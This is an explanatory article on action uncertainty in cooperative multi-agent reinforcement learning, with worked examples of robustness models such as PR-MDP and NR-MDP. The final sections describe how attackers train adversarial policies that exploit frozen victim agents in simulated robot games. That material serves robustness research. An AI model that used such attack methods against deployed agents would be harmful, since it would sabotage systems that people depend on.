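# Action uncertainty in multi-agent reinforcement learning

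## Why a trained team depends on every agent keeping to its policy

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn, by trial and error, how to act in an environment they share. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a robot, a traffic signal or a unit in a video game. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested trained teams in four applications: traffic control, voltage control in power grids, quadrotor swarms and robotic hands. MARL agents usually learn together in a simulator and then apply what they have learned.

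An agent's learned policy is the rule for choosing actions that it acquires in training and should follow in use. Action uncertainty is uncertainty about whether the agent carries out the action its policy chose. A single robot with an unreliable motor faces this uncertainty, but in a team the damage can spread. Each agent learned its policy alongside teammates who behaved in a particular way, so a failure in one agent can leave the others doing the wrong thing.

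### States, rewards and games

At each time step the environment is in a state, a full description of the situation. An agent typically receives only an observation, a partial view of that state. Every agent then picks an action, and these actions together form the joint action. The environment moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the joint action, and produces a reward, a number that scores the step. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, rewards of 0, 0 and 10 give a return of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1.

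A policy π maps what an agent has observed to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on.

The general model of several such agents is the Markov game. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu et al., 2017) uses a partially observable version in which each agent has its own set of actions, observations and reward, so the agents' interests may coincide, conflict or do some of both. If all the rewards are identical, the game is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP (*A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment*, 2023). *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines a Dec-POMDP by its agents, states,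 action sets and observation sets, a transition function T(s, a, s′), one reward function R(s, a) for the whole team, a rule for which observations follow which joint actions, a horizon (the number of steps) and a discount factor. A solution is a joint policy, which consists of one local policy per agent. Each local policy chooses the agent's next action using only that agent's own history of actions and observations. In the worst case, the time needed to find the best joint policy exactly grows roughly as an exponential of an exponential, so practical methods look for good solutions that may not be the best.

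An invented one-step game illustrates most of what follows. Two warehouse robots, A and B, can each either lift one end of a heavy crate or sort parcels. If both lift, they can move the crate. If A lifts alone, the crate tips over and ruins the parcels. If B lifts alone, the crate stays where it is and A's sorting still earns some reward.

| Team reward | B lifts | B sorts |
|---|---|---|
| **A lifts** | 10 | 0 |
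| **A sorts** | 4 | 6 |

### How the agents learn

Most current methods use centralised training with decentralised execution, which *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) describes as the dominant scheme in research and applications. During training, the algorithm may use anything the simulator can supply, including the true state, every agent's observations and actions, and the other agents' policies. After training, each agent acts on its own history alone. Much of the appeal is that robots trained this way need no radio link to one another. But without one, agent A cannot look up what agent B is about to do. A can respond to B only through what its own sensors detect, and only in ways that were rewarded during training.

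**Q-learning** keeps an estimate of the Q-function and, apart from some random exploration, takes the action with the highest estimate. After each step it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where r is the reward, s′ the next state and η the learning rate; the maximum runs over the next actions a′. The bracket is the gap between a fresh estimate and the old one. In independent Q-learning, the simplest multi-agent version, each agent runs this update on its own actions and treats its teammates as part of the environment. Suppose robot A starts with an estimate of 0 for lifting and η = 0.1. The game ends after one step, so there is no next-state term. Two lifts with B's help raise the estimate to 1 and then to 1.9; one lift during which B goes off to sort lowers it to 1.71. If B lifts 95% of the time in training, A's estimates end up near 9.5 for lifting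 and near 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 6 = 4.1 for sorting. Those figures describe the crate and B's habits at once. Amato gives the general formula, in which each outcome counts in proportion to how often the other agents' actions produced it during training.

**Proximal policy optimisation (PPO)** adjusts the policy directly. It relies on the advantage of an action, meaning how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that situation, and makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Large updates can wreck a policy, so in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), Schulman, Wolski and colleagues limit them. Let w be the action's new probability divided by its old one and Â its estimated advantage. PPO maximises the average of

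min( w Â, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â ),

where "clip" cuts w off at the two limits and ε is typically 0.2. If A lifts half the time and B always lifts, A's average reward is 7 and lifting has an advantage of 3. Raising the probability of lifting from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the objective from 3 to 3.6; going on to 0.7 adds nothing, so the update has no reason to go further in one round. Now let B always sort. A's average is 3, lifting has an advantage of −3, and the same rule pushes A the other way. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit on the updates, although a single task accounts for the negative sign.

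**Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO)** is PPO with a critic, a second network that estimates returns and is used only in training, whose input includes global information about the team. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) compared it with independent PPO, whose critic has only local input, and with several established methods on four sets of cooperative tasks. In the StarCraft battles, the two PPO variants performed similarly, and in most of them did at least as well as QMIX, a leading Q-learning method. In the card game Hanabi, the global input mattered more as the team grew. With two players, MAPPO scored 23.89 on average and independent PPO scored 24.00, but with five players MAPPO scored 23.04 and independent PPO 20.75. Every agent in these tests followed its learned policy, so the results measure clean performance, the return a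 team earns when no agent deviates.

Lowe and colleagues introduced **multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG)**, which suits continuous actions such as a force or a steering angle. They showed that plain policy gradients can become less reliable as the number of agents grows. If N agents each choose between two actions at random and earn a reward only when all choose alike, the chance that a single sample moves the policies in the right direction is proportional to 0.5 to the power N. MADDPG therefore gives each agent a critic that scores the joint action, and each agent adjusts its own action to raise the score. Suppose robots A and B lift to heights a and b, and the team earns 10 − (a − b)². With B at 3 and A at 1, the score rises at a rate of 4 per unit of a, so A's policy moves up until it reaches 3 and the reward reaches 10. If B's motor later stalls at 0, A still lifts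 to 3, so the team earns only 1.

### Best responses to particular partners

A policy is a best response if no other policy would earn a higher return with the same partners. Any optimal joint policy consists of best responses, since otherwise one agent could raise the team's return by changing only its own policy. In each of the training methods above, the learning signal measures how good an action is given the agent's current teammates. An independent Q-learner whose partners keep their policies fixed is solving a single-agent problem, and Amato notes that the solution is a best response to those partners. MAPPO's critic estimates the value of the team's current policies. MADDPG's critic computes the value of the next step on the assumption that every agent will follow its current policy.

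The crate game has two joint policies in which neither robot gains by switching alone. Both robots can lift, which earns the team 10, or both can sort, which earns 6. One training run may end with both lifting and another with both sorting. If robot A from the first run is then paired with robot B from the second, the team earns 0, and the opposite pairing earns 4. Yet all four policies work with the partners they trained with, and no robot has broken down. Amato describes a related failure in which two joint policies are equally good, and agents with correct individual Q-values still miss the optimum because each picks its part from a different joint policy.

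Small lapses by B don't necessarily change A's best choice. If B sorts instead of lifting with probability q, A's expected reward is 10(1 − q) for lifting and 4 + 2q for sorting, so lifting is better as long as B sorts less than half the time. If B sorts more often than that, A's policy of lifting becomes the worse choice, even though A has not changed.

Some training methods widen the gap by design. Distributed Q-learning, another method that Amato covers, raises an estimate after a better outcome but never lowers it after a worse one. The rationale is that a teammate's mistakes in training are mostly exploration and will stop. Robot A would then value lifting at 10 and sorting at 6 no matter how often B had let go of the crate. This helps two learners find the best joint policy, but it discards the evidence A would need to plan for an unreliable partner.

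Lowe and colleagues recognised a version of this problem in 2017. They wrote that agents in competitive games can do well by overfitting to their competitors, but that the resulting policies are brittle and may fail once the competitors change strategy. To counter this, they trained several sub-policies per agent and drew one at random for each episode. Agents can overfit to teammates in the same way, and they have even more reason to count on a teammate's cooperation.

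### When the partner becomes an opponent

Suppose an attacker takes control of B and wants the team to fail. The game becomes zero-sum, meaning that one side gains exactly what the other loses, and each entry in the table above is now A's gain and the attacker's loss. If A commits to lifting, the attacker makes B sort and A gets 0. If A commits to sorting, the attacker makes B lift and A gets 4. The max-min value is the best of these worst cases, which is 4 if A has to commit to one action.

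A can do better by randomising if the attacker must choose B's action before seeing what A does. If A lifts with probability p, the expected reward is 4 + 6p when B lifts and 6 − 6p when B sorts. At p = 1/6 the expected reward is 5 whatever the attacker does, and no other p guarantees as much. However, this policy also earns an average of 5 when B keeps to its policy and lifts, which is half of what the trained pair would have earned.

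A team whose members all cooperate does not need to randomise because, according to Amato, a Dec-POMDP always has an optimal joint policy that is deterministic. If a teammate may be hostile, an equilibrium in deterministic policies may not exist. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) point this out in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* and conclude that the optimal policies for such teams are stochastic.

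Robust reinforcement learning applies the max-min idea to whole policies. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, state the objective as

max over π, min over U, of J(π, U),

where J is the expected return and U is the uncertain element, which may take any value in a set that the modeller lays down. A great deal hangs on that set. If the attacker gets hold of B with a chance of only one in ten and B otherwise lifts, A can still count on 9 by lifting, and lifting is again the right choice.

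### What makes an agent deviate

Many of the causes that researchers cite are ordinary engineering problems. Xu and colleagues list noise in the actuators (the motors and other parts that carry out commands), limits on their power, and actuator failure. Software errors can have the same effect. An attacker who takes over an agent differs by targeting the team's weak point, dropping the crate because A is lifting, while a motor that stalls does so regardless of what A is doing.

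Lost communication is harder to classify. Li and colleagues (2025) give the example that interference can make a robot swarm lose its coordination. If the lost signal was a command to the motors, the executed action differs from the chosen one, which is action uncertainty in the strict sense. If the signal carried information that the policy needed to choose an action, the fault is in the observation.

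Researchers commonly separate three kinds of uncertainty. Under observation uncertainty, the agent's input is wrong. For example, a smudged camera hides the crate, and B's policy responds correctly to the false input by choosing to sort. Under action uncertainty, B's policy chooses to lift, but the arm does something else. Under environment uncertainty, both robots perceive and act as they should, but the world responds differently from the simulator, perhaps because the real crate is heavier. These kinds are easy to tell apart from inside B but much harder from A's position, since A ends up lifting alone whether B cannot see the crate or cannot move its arm. The distinction still matters for training, because a policy trained to withstand one kind of uncertainty may fail under another.

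## How deviation from a learned policy is modelled

A model of deviation describes how the action a policy chooses becomes the action that is executed. Xu and colleagues write this step as a function from the chosen action to the executed action, and they apply the max-min objective to it. No policy can protect against an unrestricted function, so useful models restrict it. Many later papers build on two restrictions from *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019). Both concern a single agent in a Markov decision process (MDP), a Markov game with one player.

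### Replaced actions and disturbed actions

In the probabilistic action-robust MDP, or PR-MDP, the agent's action goes through with probability 1 − α. With probability α, an adversary's action takes its place. If π is the learned policy and π̄ the adversary's policy, the executed action follows the mixture

(1 − α) π(a | s) + α π̄(a | s).

At every step, a new random draw determines whether the action from π or the one from π̄ is executed. The robust value of π is its expected return against the most harmful π̄, and the optimal policy is the one with the highest robust value.

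The noisy action-robust MDP, or NR-MDP, mixes the actions themselves. If the agent chooses a and the adversary chooses ā, the environment receives

(1 − α) a + α ā

at every step. Here α sets the size of the disturbance and not its frequency. The formula only makes sense for actions that one can average, such as forces or steering angles. Nothing lies 10% of the way from lifting a crate to sorting parcels. The PR-MDP works for both kinds of action.

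Suppose a robot can push with any force from −1 to 1. It chooses 1, the adversary chooses −1, and α is 0.1. In the PR-MDP, the robot pushes with force 1 on 90% of steps, on average, and with force −1 on the rest. In the NR-MDP, it pushes with force 0.8 on every step. The average force is 0.8 in both cases, but Tessler and colleagues compare the PR-MDP to someone suddenly shoving the robot, and the NR-MDP to a constant opposing force, such as the extra weight of a robot that is heavier than its simulated version. Extra weight would normally count as environment uncertainty, so the boundary between action and environment uncertainty is not strict.

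*Neetyabhas* (2026), a framework for simulating public policy, applies the NR-MDP outside robotics, to people who act against a government's directive, such as lockdown violators. The framework describes α as the percentage of adversarial actions, which sounds closer to the PR-MDP, but the two readings can coincide for a large population. If 10% of people ignore a stay-at-home order and everyone else obeys it, the share at home is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, the same value as the action mixture gives.

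### When a deterministic policy is enough

Games against an adversary often reward unpredictability, but the PR-MDP does not. Tessler and colleagues prove that it always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and uses the same rule at every step. The reason is that either the agent's action or the adversary's action takes effect, never both. Let q(s, a) be the immediate reward for a plus the discounted robust value of the state that follows. The best the agent can guarantee in state s is then

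(1 − α) max q(s, a) + α min q(s, a),

where the maximum is the agent's choice and the minimum is the adversary's. Neither choice appears in the other's half of the formula. The agent can simply take the action with the highest q, and it gains nothing by hiding that action from the adversary. It also makes no difference which of them commits first.

The agent's best policy can still depend on α. In a problem that lasts one step, the best action is the same for every α below 1, because the agent's choice only matters when it is carried out. Over several steps, q includes the damage that later replacements may do. Suppose a robot can get a return of 10 by walking along a ledge or 8 by taking a detour. At one point on the ledge, a replaced action would send it over the edge, for a return of −100; replacements anywhere else do no harm. The expected return from the ledge is 10(1 − α) − 100α = 10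 − 110α, so the detour is better once α exceeds about 1.8%.

The NR-MDP does not split in this way, since both actions enter the same reward. Tessler and colleagues show the consequence with a problem that has one state, actions between −1 and 1, and a reward equal to the square of the executed action, so large actions in either direction are good. If the agent always chooses 1, the adversary chooses −1 and the reward is (1 − 2α)², as long as α is at most 0.5. For larger α, the adversary can cancel the agent's action completely. If the agent instead chooses 1 or −1 with equal probability, any action b by the adversary is as likely to reinforce the agent's action as to oppose it. The average reward is then (1 − α)² + α²b², which the adversary minimises by choosing b = 0. With α = 0.2, the fixed action gives a reward of 0.36 and the random choice gives an average of 0.64.

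In the PR-MDP with the same reward and α = 0.2, always choosing 1 earns 0.8, because the adversary's most harmful replacement is 0 and it takes effect in one step out of five.

The coin flip helps only if the adversary must act before seeing the result. An adversary that saw the agent's action first would push the other way each time and hold the reward to 0.36 again. The order of moves is therefore part of the model, and it can determine whether a random policy helps.

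### Why a team may need to randomise

If an adversary replaces robot B's action in a team, robot A's action is still executed, and the reward depends on both actions. The most harmful replacement for B therefore depends on A's policy, so the PR-MDP's separation of the agent's action from the adversary's no longer holds.

Return to the crate game, in which B's learned policy is to lift. If A lifts with probability p, and an adversary replaces B's action with probability α, A's expected reward is

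(1 − α)(4 + 6p) + α min(4 + 6p, 6 − 6p).

The adversary knows p but has to choose before it sees what A does. Randomising helps A only if B deviates more than half the time (α > 0.5). Below that, A does best by always lifting (p = 1), because it gives up so much by not lifting when B is reliable. At α = 0.6, always lifting and always sorting each earn 4, but lifting one time in six earns 5. The deterministic result for single agents therefore doesn't carry over to teams, although a small chance of deviation need not call for a random policy.

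Li and colleagues (2023) make simultaneous action an explicit part of their team model, which is why a deterministic equilibrium may not exist there.

Two or more defenders may need to randomise together, which adds a further difficulty. Game theorists have studied this outside reinforcement learning. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) analyses the best strategies for a team that shares a goal, faces one adversary and cannot correlate its members' choices. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) describes the same restriction, under which each member randomises independently of the others.

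Suppose two robots must leave a room by the same door while a third, compromised robot blocks one of the two doors. The team earns 10 if both robots pick the open door and 0 otherwise. If they always use the left door, the adversary blocks it and they earn 0. If one shared coin flip sends both to the same door, they earn 5 on average. If each flips its own coin, both pick the open door a quarter of the time, so they earn 2.5 on average. Agents that act only on their own histories have to flip separate coins, unless they get a shared list of random numbers before they start. A compromised teammate might have the same list, which could let it predict their door and block it.

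The team-maxmin value of this game is 2.5, the most the team can guarantee when its members randomise separately. According to *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games*, no equilibrium is better for the team than the team-maxmin equilibrium, but the worst can be much worse. Training that settles at an equilibrium may therefore still leave the team less protected than it could have been.

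### Deviation as uncertainty about transitions

Before anyone wrote down action-robust models, researchers had a general theory for agents that do not know exactly how their environment works. In a robust MDP, the transition probabilities and rewards may take any values in an uncertainty set, and the agent plans for the worst of them. Action uncertainty is a special case. When an adversary acts with probability α, the agent's own action a leads to the next state s′ with probability

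P̃(s′ | s, a) = (1 − α) P(s′ | s, a) + α P(s′ | s, π̄),

where the last term is the chance of reaching s′ when the adversary acts. The reward changes in the same way. Letting π̄ run over all possible policies produces an uncertainty set, and Tessler and colleagues show that the optimal PR-MDP policy is also optimal against the worst model in that set.

This saves the modeller work. To cover an uncertain robot mass directly, the modeller has to decide which masses are possible, whereas the PR-MDP requires only the number α. However, the set contains only disturbances that one of the agent's own actions could produce. It excludes a collapsing floor and any shove stronger than the robot's motors. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot handle every kind of worst case.

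Whether randomness helps also depends on the shape of the uncertainty set. Xu and colleagues note that the max-min problem is NP-hard for sets of arbitrary shape, which means that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general, so most methods assume some structure. In an (s, a)-rectangular set, the worst case can vary independently for each state-action pair, and a deterministic optimal policy exists. In an s-rectangular set, the worst case can vary independently between states but may be linked across the actions within a state, and the optimal policy may be random. In the squared-reward example, the coin flip beats an adversary that must pick one push before seeing the agent's action, since the same push then applies to every action, but it gains nothing against an adversary that can respond to each action separately. The distinction has no effect in the PR-MDP, because the most harmful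 replacement is the same whatever action the agent chose.

Li and colleagues (2023) carry out the same conversion for teams. A joint action a becomes an executed joint action ā with some probability, and the environment then moves according to its ordinary rules:

P̃(s′ | s, a) = Σ Pr(ā | a) P(s′ | s, ā), summed over all ā.

If both warehouse robots choose to lift but B's arm sorts instead with probability 0.1, the crate moves 90% of the time and tips over 10% of the time. A simulator in which B never fails but the crate is slippery could produce the same probabilities, and A's best response would be the same. If B stays faulty for a whole episode, the conversion must also include the fault in the state, because the next outcome depends on it even though A cannot see it.

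The robust Markov game extends the robust MDP to multiple agents. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) treats the uncertainty as an extra player, called nature, that picks the worst rewards and transitions in the uncertainty set for each agent separately. If the states and actions are finite in number and the uncertainty sets are closed and bounded, a robust equilibrium exists, in which no agent can raise its worst-case return by changing only its own policy.

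That guarantee concerns agents that choose whether to deviate from the equilibrium. It does not directly protect against a teammate whose motor has failed, because the fault can cause a deviation regardless of incentives. Zhang and colleagues study mistakes in the model, which they distinguish from earlier work on opponents whose policies change after training. To cover faulty teammates, the modeller has to include the effects of their actions in the uncertainty set, as in the formula above.

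One way to model deviation from a learned policy is to allow every transition within a certain distance of the expected one. Replacing actions with probability α changes the chance of any event in the next state by at most α, so a set that permits all changes of that size must include the deviations. It also includes many changes that no teammate could cause, so the resulting policy may be more cautious than necessary. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) uses sets defined by this distance, which is called total variation. Each agent in its model prepares for the combined uncertainty from all the others, without tracking each source separately.

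Their reason is partly the amount of data that learning requires. For several earlier methods, the proven bound on the number of samples grows with the product of the agents' action counts, which is 3,125 for five agents with five actions each. A method for small state spaces that uses the combined form of uncertainty replaces the product with a sum, which is 25 in this example. Gai and Shi also avoid the product, and their method applies to very large state spaces if the expected transitions and rewards have a certain linear structure. However, their bound grows with the ninth power of the number of steps in an episode, so the result is mainly theoretical for now.

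### Who deviates

A team model has to specify which agents may deviate and how often. Li and colleagues (2025) use the PR-MDP mixture in their tests, with ε in place of α. In one setting every agent deviates with probability 0.1, and in the other a single agent deviates with probability 0.2.

A lower deviation probability per agent can still cause more disruption overall if it applies to more agents. If five agents deviate independently with probability 0.1 each, the chance of at least one deviation in a given step is 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%, and the chance of two or more at once is 8%. If only one agent deviates, with probability 0.2, the chance of a deviation is 20% and two agents never deviate at once. In the second case, though, the defenders have a persistent weak point, which an adversary may be able to exploit.

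The gap widens with the size of the team. The power-grid tasks in the same study have between 6 and 38 agents. If each agent deviates at a rate of 0.1, the chance of at least one deviation in a step is 47% with 6 agents and 98% with 38. A robustness score measured at a fixed α therefore reflects a much harder condition for a large team than for a small one.

In a K-of-N attack, the attacker controls K agents in a team of N and leaves the rest alone. A team of ten has 10 possible single targets, 45 possible pairs and 120 possible groups of three, so a policy that must withstand K = 3 has to cope with all 120 groups. Li and colleagues (2023) assume that K is 1. M3DDPG, a robust version of MADDPG, assumes that all agents may act adversarially together but restricts how far their actions can move. Li and colleagues consider it too conservative to assume that all agents may be adversarial, because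 an attacker is unlikely to gain control of every agent.

### When deviations happen

A deviation may last for one step or for the whole episode. A brief power fluctuation fits a model such as the PR-MDP, which randomly draws at each step whether the agent deviates. A burnt-out motor or a hijacked robot fits a model in which each agent has a type, a hidden label that marks it as cooperative or adversarial. In the model of Li and colleagues (2023), the attacker selects the types at the start of an episode and cannot change them until the next one. All of an adversarial agent's actions are replaced.

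These two models can produce the same average number of deviations but spread them very differently across episodes. Suppose an episode has 20 steps and α is 0.1. If B deviates independently with probability α at each step, it deviates twice per episode on average, and only 12% of episodes have no deviations. If B instead has a 10% chance of being adversarial for the whole episode, the average is still two, but 90% of episodes have no deviations and B deviates at every step in the other 10%.

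Whether a fault persists affects what the defenders can learn during an episode. If lapses are independent and occur at a known rate, seeing B drop the crate doesn't change the probability that B will drop it again. If the fault lasts the whole episode, a single drop may be enough to show that B is unreliable, and A can adapt. Methods that track beliefs about a teammate's type depend on this second assumption. Li and colleagues (2023) mention intermittent attacks, attacks on several agents, and types with more than two values as extensions of their model.

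### How a deviating agent acts

The mildest common assumption is that a deviating agent acts at random. *MAGIC* (2026), a paper on a method for measuring how agents influence one another, includes a test with random deviations on a StarCraft map. With a set probability, p_slip, the simulator replaces an agent's chosen action with one drawn uniformly from the valid actions. The draw can return the original action, so actions change slightly less often than p_slip suggests. With ten valid actions and a p_slip of 0.1, an agent's action changes in 9% of steps.

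Li and colleagues (2025) use random actions as a baseline and add limited computing resources to the causes of deviation already mentioned. They also test two harmful kinds of deviation. A greedy worst-case agent picks the action with the lowest Q-value. If the training method supplies no Q-function, it picks the action to which its learned policy assigns the lowest probability, although that action isn't always damaging. A learned worst-case agent uses reinforcement learning to minimise the team's return over the entire episode.

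The greedy agent can miss damage that takes more than one step, because its Q-values are calculated on the assumption that every agent, including the deviating one, returns to its learned policy after one step. Suppose a hijacked robot can either drop a parcel, which reduces the team's reward by 1, or step towards a doorway, which alone has no effect on the reward. Two steps in a row would block the doorway and reduce the reward by 10. The greedy agent drops two parcels, which reduces the reward by only 2. A learned adversary can discover how to block the doorway if training explores enough, but otherwise the damage it does understates the worst case.

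Any comparison of deviations has to consider both how often an agent deviates and how it deviates. Li and colleagues (2025) give a probability of 0.2 for single-agent deviations in their main text, which amounts to occasional interference, but in their appendix the learned worst-case agent deviates with probability 1, which is a complete takeover. A difference in damage between that agent and a random one could therefore come from the frequency of the deviations as much as from the learning.

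### What the defenders know

In the model of Li and colleagues (2023), the defenders use the usual centralised training and decentralised execution. Once deployed, they don't know which agents are adversarial, and their policies stay fixed during an attack. The adversary has more information, because its policy can depend on every agent's type.

The crate game gives a rough estimate of how much A loses by not knowing B's type. Suppose B is adversarial with probability 0.1. If A doesn't know B's type, its best policy is to lift, which earns 9 on average. If A did know, it would lift with a cooperative B to earn 10 and use the random policy against an adversarial B to earn 5, for an average of 9.5, or 0.5 more per game.

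The models also differ in whether defenders know α. *MAGIC* uses the same p_slip in training and evaluation, so its agents have already practised at the noise level used in the test. Maintenance records might supply an estimate of α for a motor that sometimes fails. An attacker who has never struck before has no comparable record, so the designer's choice of α partly reflects a judgement about how much clean performance the team should give up for protection. Tessler and colleagues point out that α may also depend on the state, which would suit a robot that is more likely to slip on a ramp.

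### A risky action and a safe one

A small example shows how much these choices matter. An agent has two actions. The risky action pays 10 if its partner cooperates and −10 if the partner deviates, while the safe action always pays 6. If the partner deviates with probability α, the risky action is worth

10(1 − α) − 10α = 10 − 20α.

This equals 6 when α is 0.2. Below that the agent should take the risky action, and above it the safe one.

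| α | Risky action | Safe action | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | Risky |
| 0.1 | 8 | 6 | Risky |
| 0.2 | 6 | 6 | Equal |
| 0.3 | 4 | 6 | Safe |
| 1 | −10 | 6 | Safe |

A model that assumes the partner will always deviate uses only the last row, so the agent plays safe however reliable the partner is. If the partner deviates 5% of the time, the risky action is worth 9 and the agent loses 3 points per step by playing safe. Underestimating α can lose just as much. An agent that plans for 0.1 takes the risky action, and if the true figure is 0.4, it earns 2 instead of 6. Randomising between the two actions doesn't help here, because the safe payoff is the same whatever the partner does.

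The threshold of 0.2 applies only if every deviation is harmful. Suppose instead that the partner has two actions, one cooperative and one harmful, and deviates by picking between them at random. Half the deviations are then harmless, so the risky action has an expected payoff of 10 − 10α and the threshold rises to 0.4. Adding partners lowers the threshold. If the risky action needs four partners to cooperate, and each deviates independently with every deviation harmful, it is the better choice only while each partner's α is below about 0.054. At α = 0.1 per partner, its expected payoff is about 3.1, roughly half that of the safe action.

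## How an opponent learns an adversarial policy

An attacker can read the most harmful action off a table in the small games above, but has to search for it in a robot simulator or a board game, usually with reinforcement learning. Much of the research on this search concerns two-player games in which the attacker controls the victim's opponent.

### The victim as part of the environment

When two agents learn at the same time, each one's best action keeps changing as the other improves. This difficulty disappears if the victim's policy is fixed. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, fold the victim into the rules of the game. If π is the victim's policy and b the adversary's action, the adversary faces the transition probabilities

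P̂(s′ | s, b) = Σ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a, b), summed over all victim actions a.

In a zero-sum game, the adversary's reward is the negative of the victim's. If the victim's policy is fixed, the game becomes a single-agent MDP for the adversary, which can then train with an ordinary algorithm such as Q-learning or PPO. The adversary doesn't need to know the victim's network weights, because it can learn by playing many games against a copy of the victim.

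In a hypothetical penalty shootout, the goalkeeper has trained against kickers who nearly always shoot the way they lean in the run-up, and it has learned to dive that way nine times out of ten. A shot scores if the keeper dives to the other side, so a kicker who leans left scores 10% of the time by shooting left and 90% of the time by shooting right. If an attacker tries both shots after leaning left and gets a reward of 1 for a goal, Q-learning ends up with values near 0.1 for shooting left and 0.9 for the feint, which is shooting right.

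A keeper that ignored the lean and dived at random would concede half of all shots, whatever the kicker did, and no keeper can guarantee conceding fewer. The trained keeper's exploitability is the gap between 90% and 50%, which is how much more often its most damaging opponent scores against it than against a perfect keeper.

The attack relies on the victim not learning during use. Gleave and colleagues consider this realistic because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it.

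### Why a worst case exists and training can miss it

Li and colleagues (2023) use the same reduction to prove that a most harmful adversary exists for any fixed set of defenders. A single attacker faces a partially observable MDP, several attackers acting together face a Dec-POMDP, and both kinds of problem have an optimal solution.

That solution can be hard to find. Gleave and colleagues reward their adversary only at the end of an episode, so an adversary that always loses at first has little to learn from. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023) write in *PATROL* that plain PPO also does little to guide the adversary towards its opponent's weaknesses. They describe an improved attack that adds a reward for changing the victim's actions as much as possible, and it succeeded more often in two simulated games. In *Imitating Opponent to Win*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen add that lessons from past games against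 the victim may not generalise. According to *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), provably optimal attacks are known only for a special case in which the attacker alters what the victim perceives.

A trained adversary gives a lower bound on exploitability. For example, an attacker who never tried a feint would score 10% of the time and conclude that the goalkeeper was nearly unbeatable.

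Reversing the sign of the victim's reward is also less suited to games that are not zero-sum. In *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) replaced this objective with one that suits both kinds of game, and their adversaries exploited victims significantly better than the earlier attack had.

### Simulated robots

Gleave and colleagues attacked policies that Bansal and colleagues had released in 2018. These victims had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps by self-play, in which an agent trains against versions of itself or of its usual opponent. The adversaries trained with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. Training one adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores.

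The experiments used four games. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout. In Sumo Humans, two humanoids each try to stay standing longer than the other, and Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged robots.

In You Shall Not Pass, the ordinary blocker won 47% of games and the adversary won 86%. The adversary never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversary in Kick and Defend never stood up either. In Sumo Humans, falling loses the game, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, less than the best ordinary opponents did.

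The attack did poorly in Sumo Ants. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is easier to attack when the opponent controls more of what the victim observes. An ant's joint positions supply 15 numbers to the victim's observation, compared with 24 for a humanoid's. But the two bodies also differ in how easily they fall over, so this comparison is weak evidence for their explanation.

To find out how the adversary was winning, the researchers blinded the victim by replacing the opponent's position in the victim's observation with a fixed value typical of the start of a game. They changed nothing else. The table gives the blocker's win rates in You Shall Not Pass.

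| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Runner is blind to the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | 47% | 78% |
| **Adversary** | 86% | 1% at most |

A runner that can't see its opponent does worse against an ordinary blocker but almost never loses to the adversary. The adversary must therefore be winning through what the runner sees, since physical obstruction would also work on a blind runner. The same is true of the hypothetical goalkeeper. If it can't see the run-up and dives at random, the share of shots it concedes rises from 10% to 50% against kickers who don't feint and falls from 90% to 50% against those who do.

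Gleave and colleagues tested whether any strange opponent would have confused these victims, using one opponent that moved at random and another that lay limp. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo games, so strangeness alone doesn't explain the defeats there. In Kick and Defend, the same opponents won between 30% and 50% of games, which suggests that those victims were simply fragile.

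The researchers also recorded the activations in the victim's network, the internal numbers it computes to choose an action. They fitted a statistical model to the activations from games against an ordinary opponent, then used it to measure how probable the activations were against other opponents. Activations were least probable against the adversary and only slightly more probable against the random opponent. Since the random opponent hardly ever won outside Kick and Defend, unusual activations can't fully explain the victim's failures. The adversary seems to have found particular unusual inputs that lead to bad actions.

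Retraining the runner against its adversary cut that adversary's win rate to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker. Retraining against both opponents worked better, though the ordinary blocker still won 57% of games, about ten points more than before retraining. When the researchers repeated the attack on the retrained runners, the new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had. They won by lying down and tripping the runner, so the retraining may have protected the runner from attacks that depend on confusing it.

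### Superhuman Go programs

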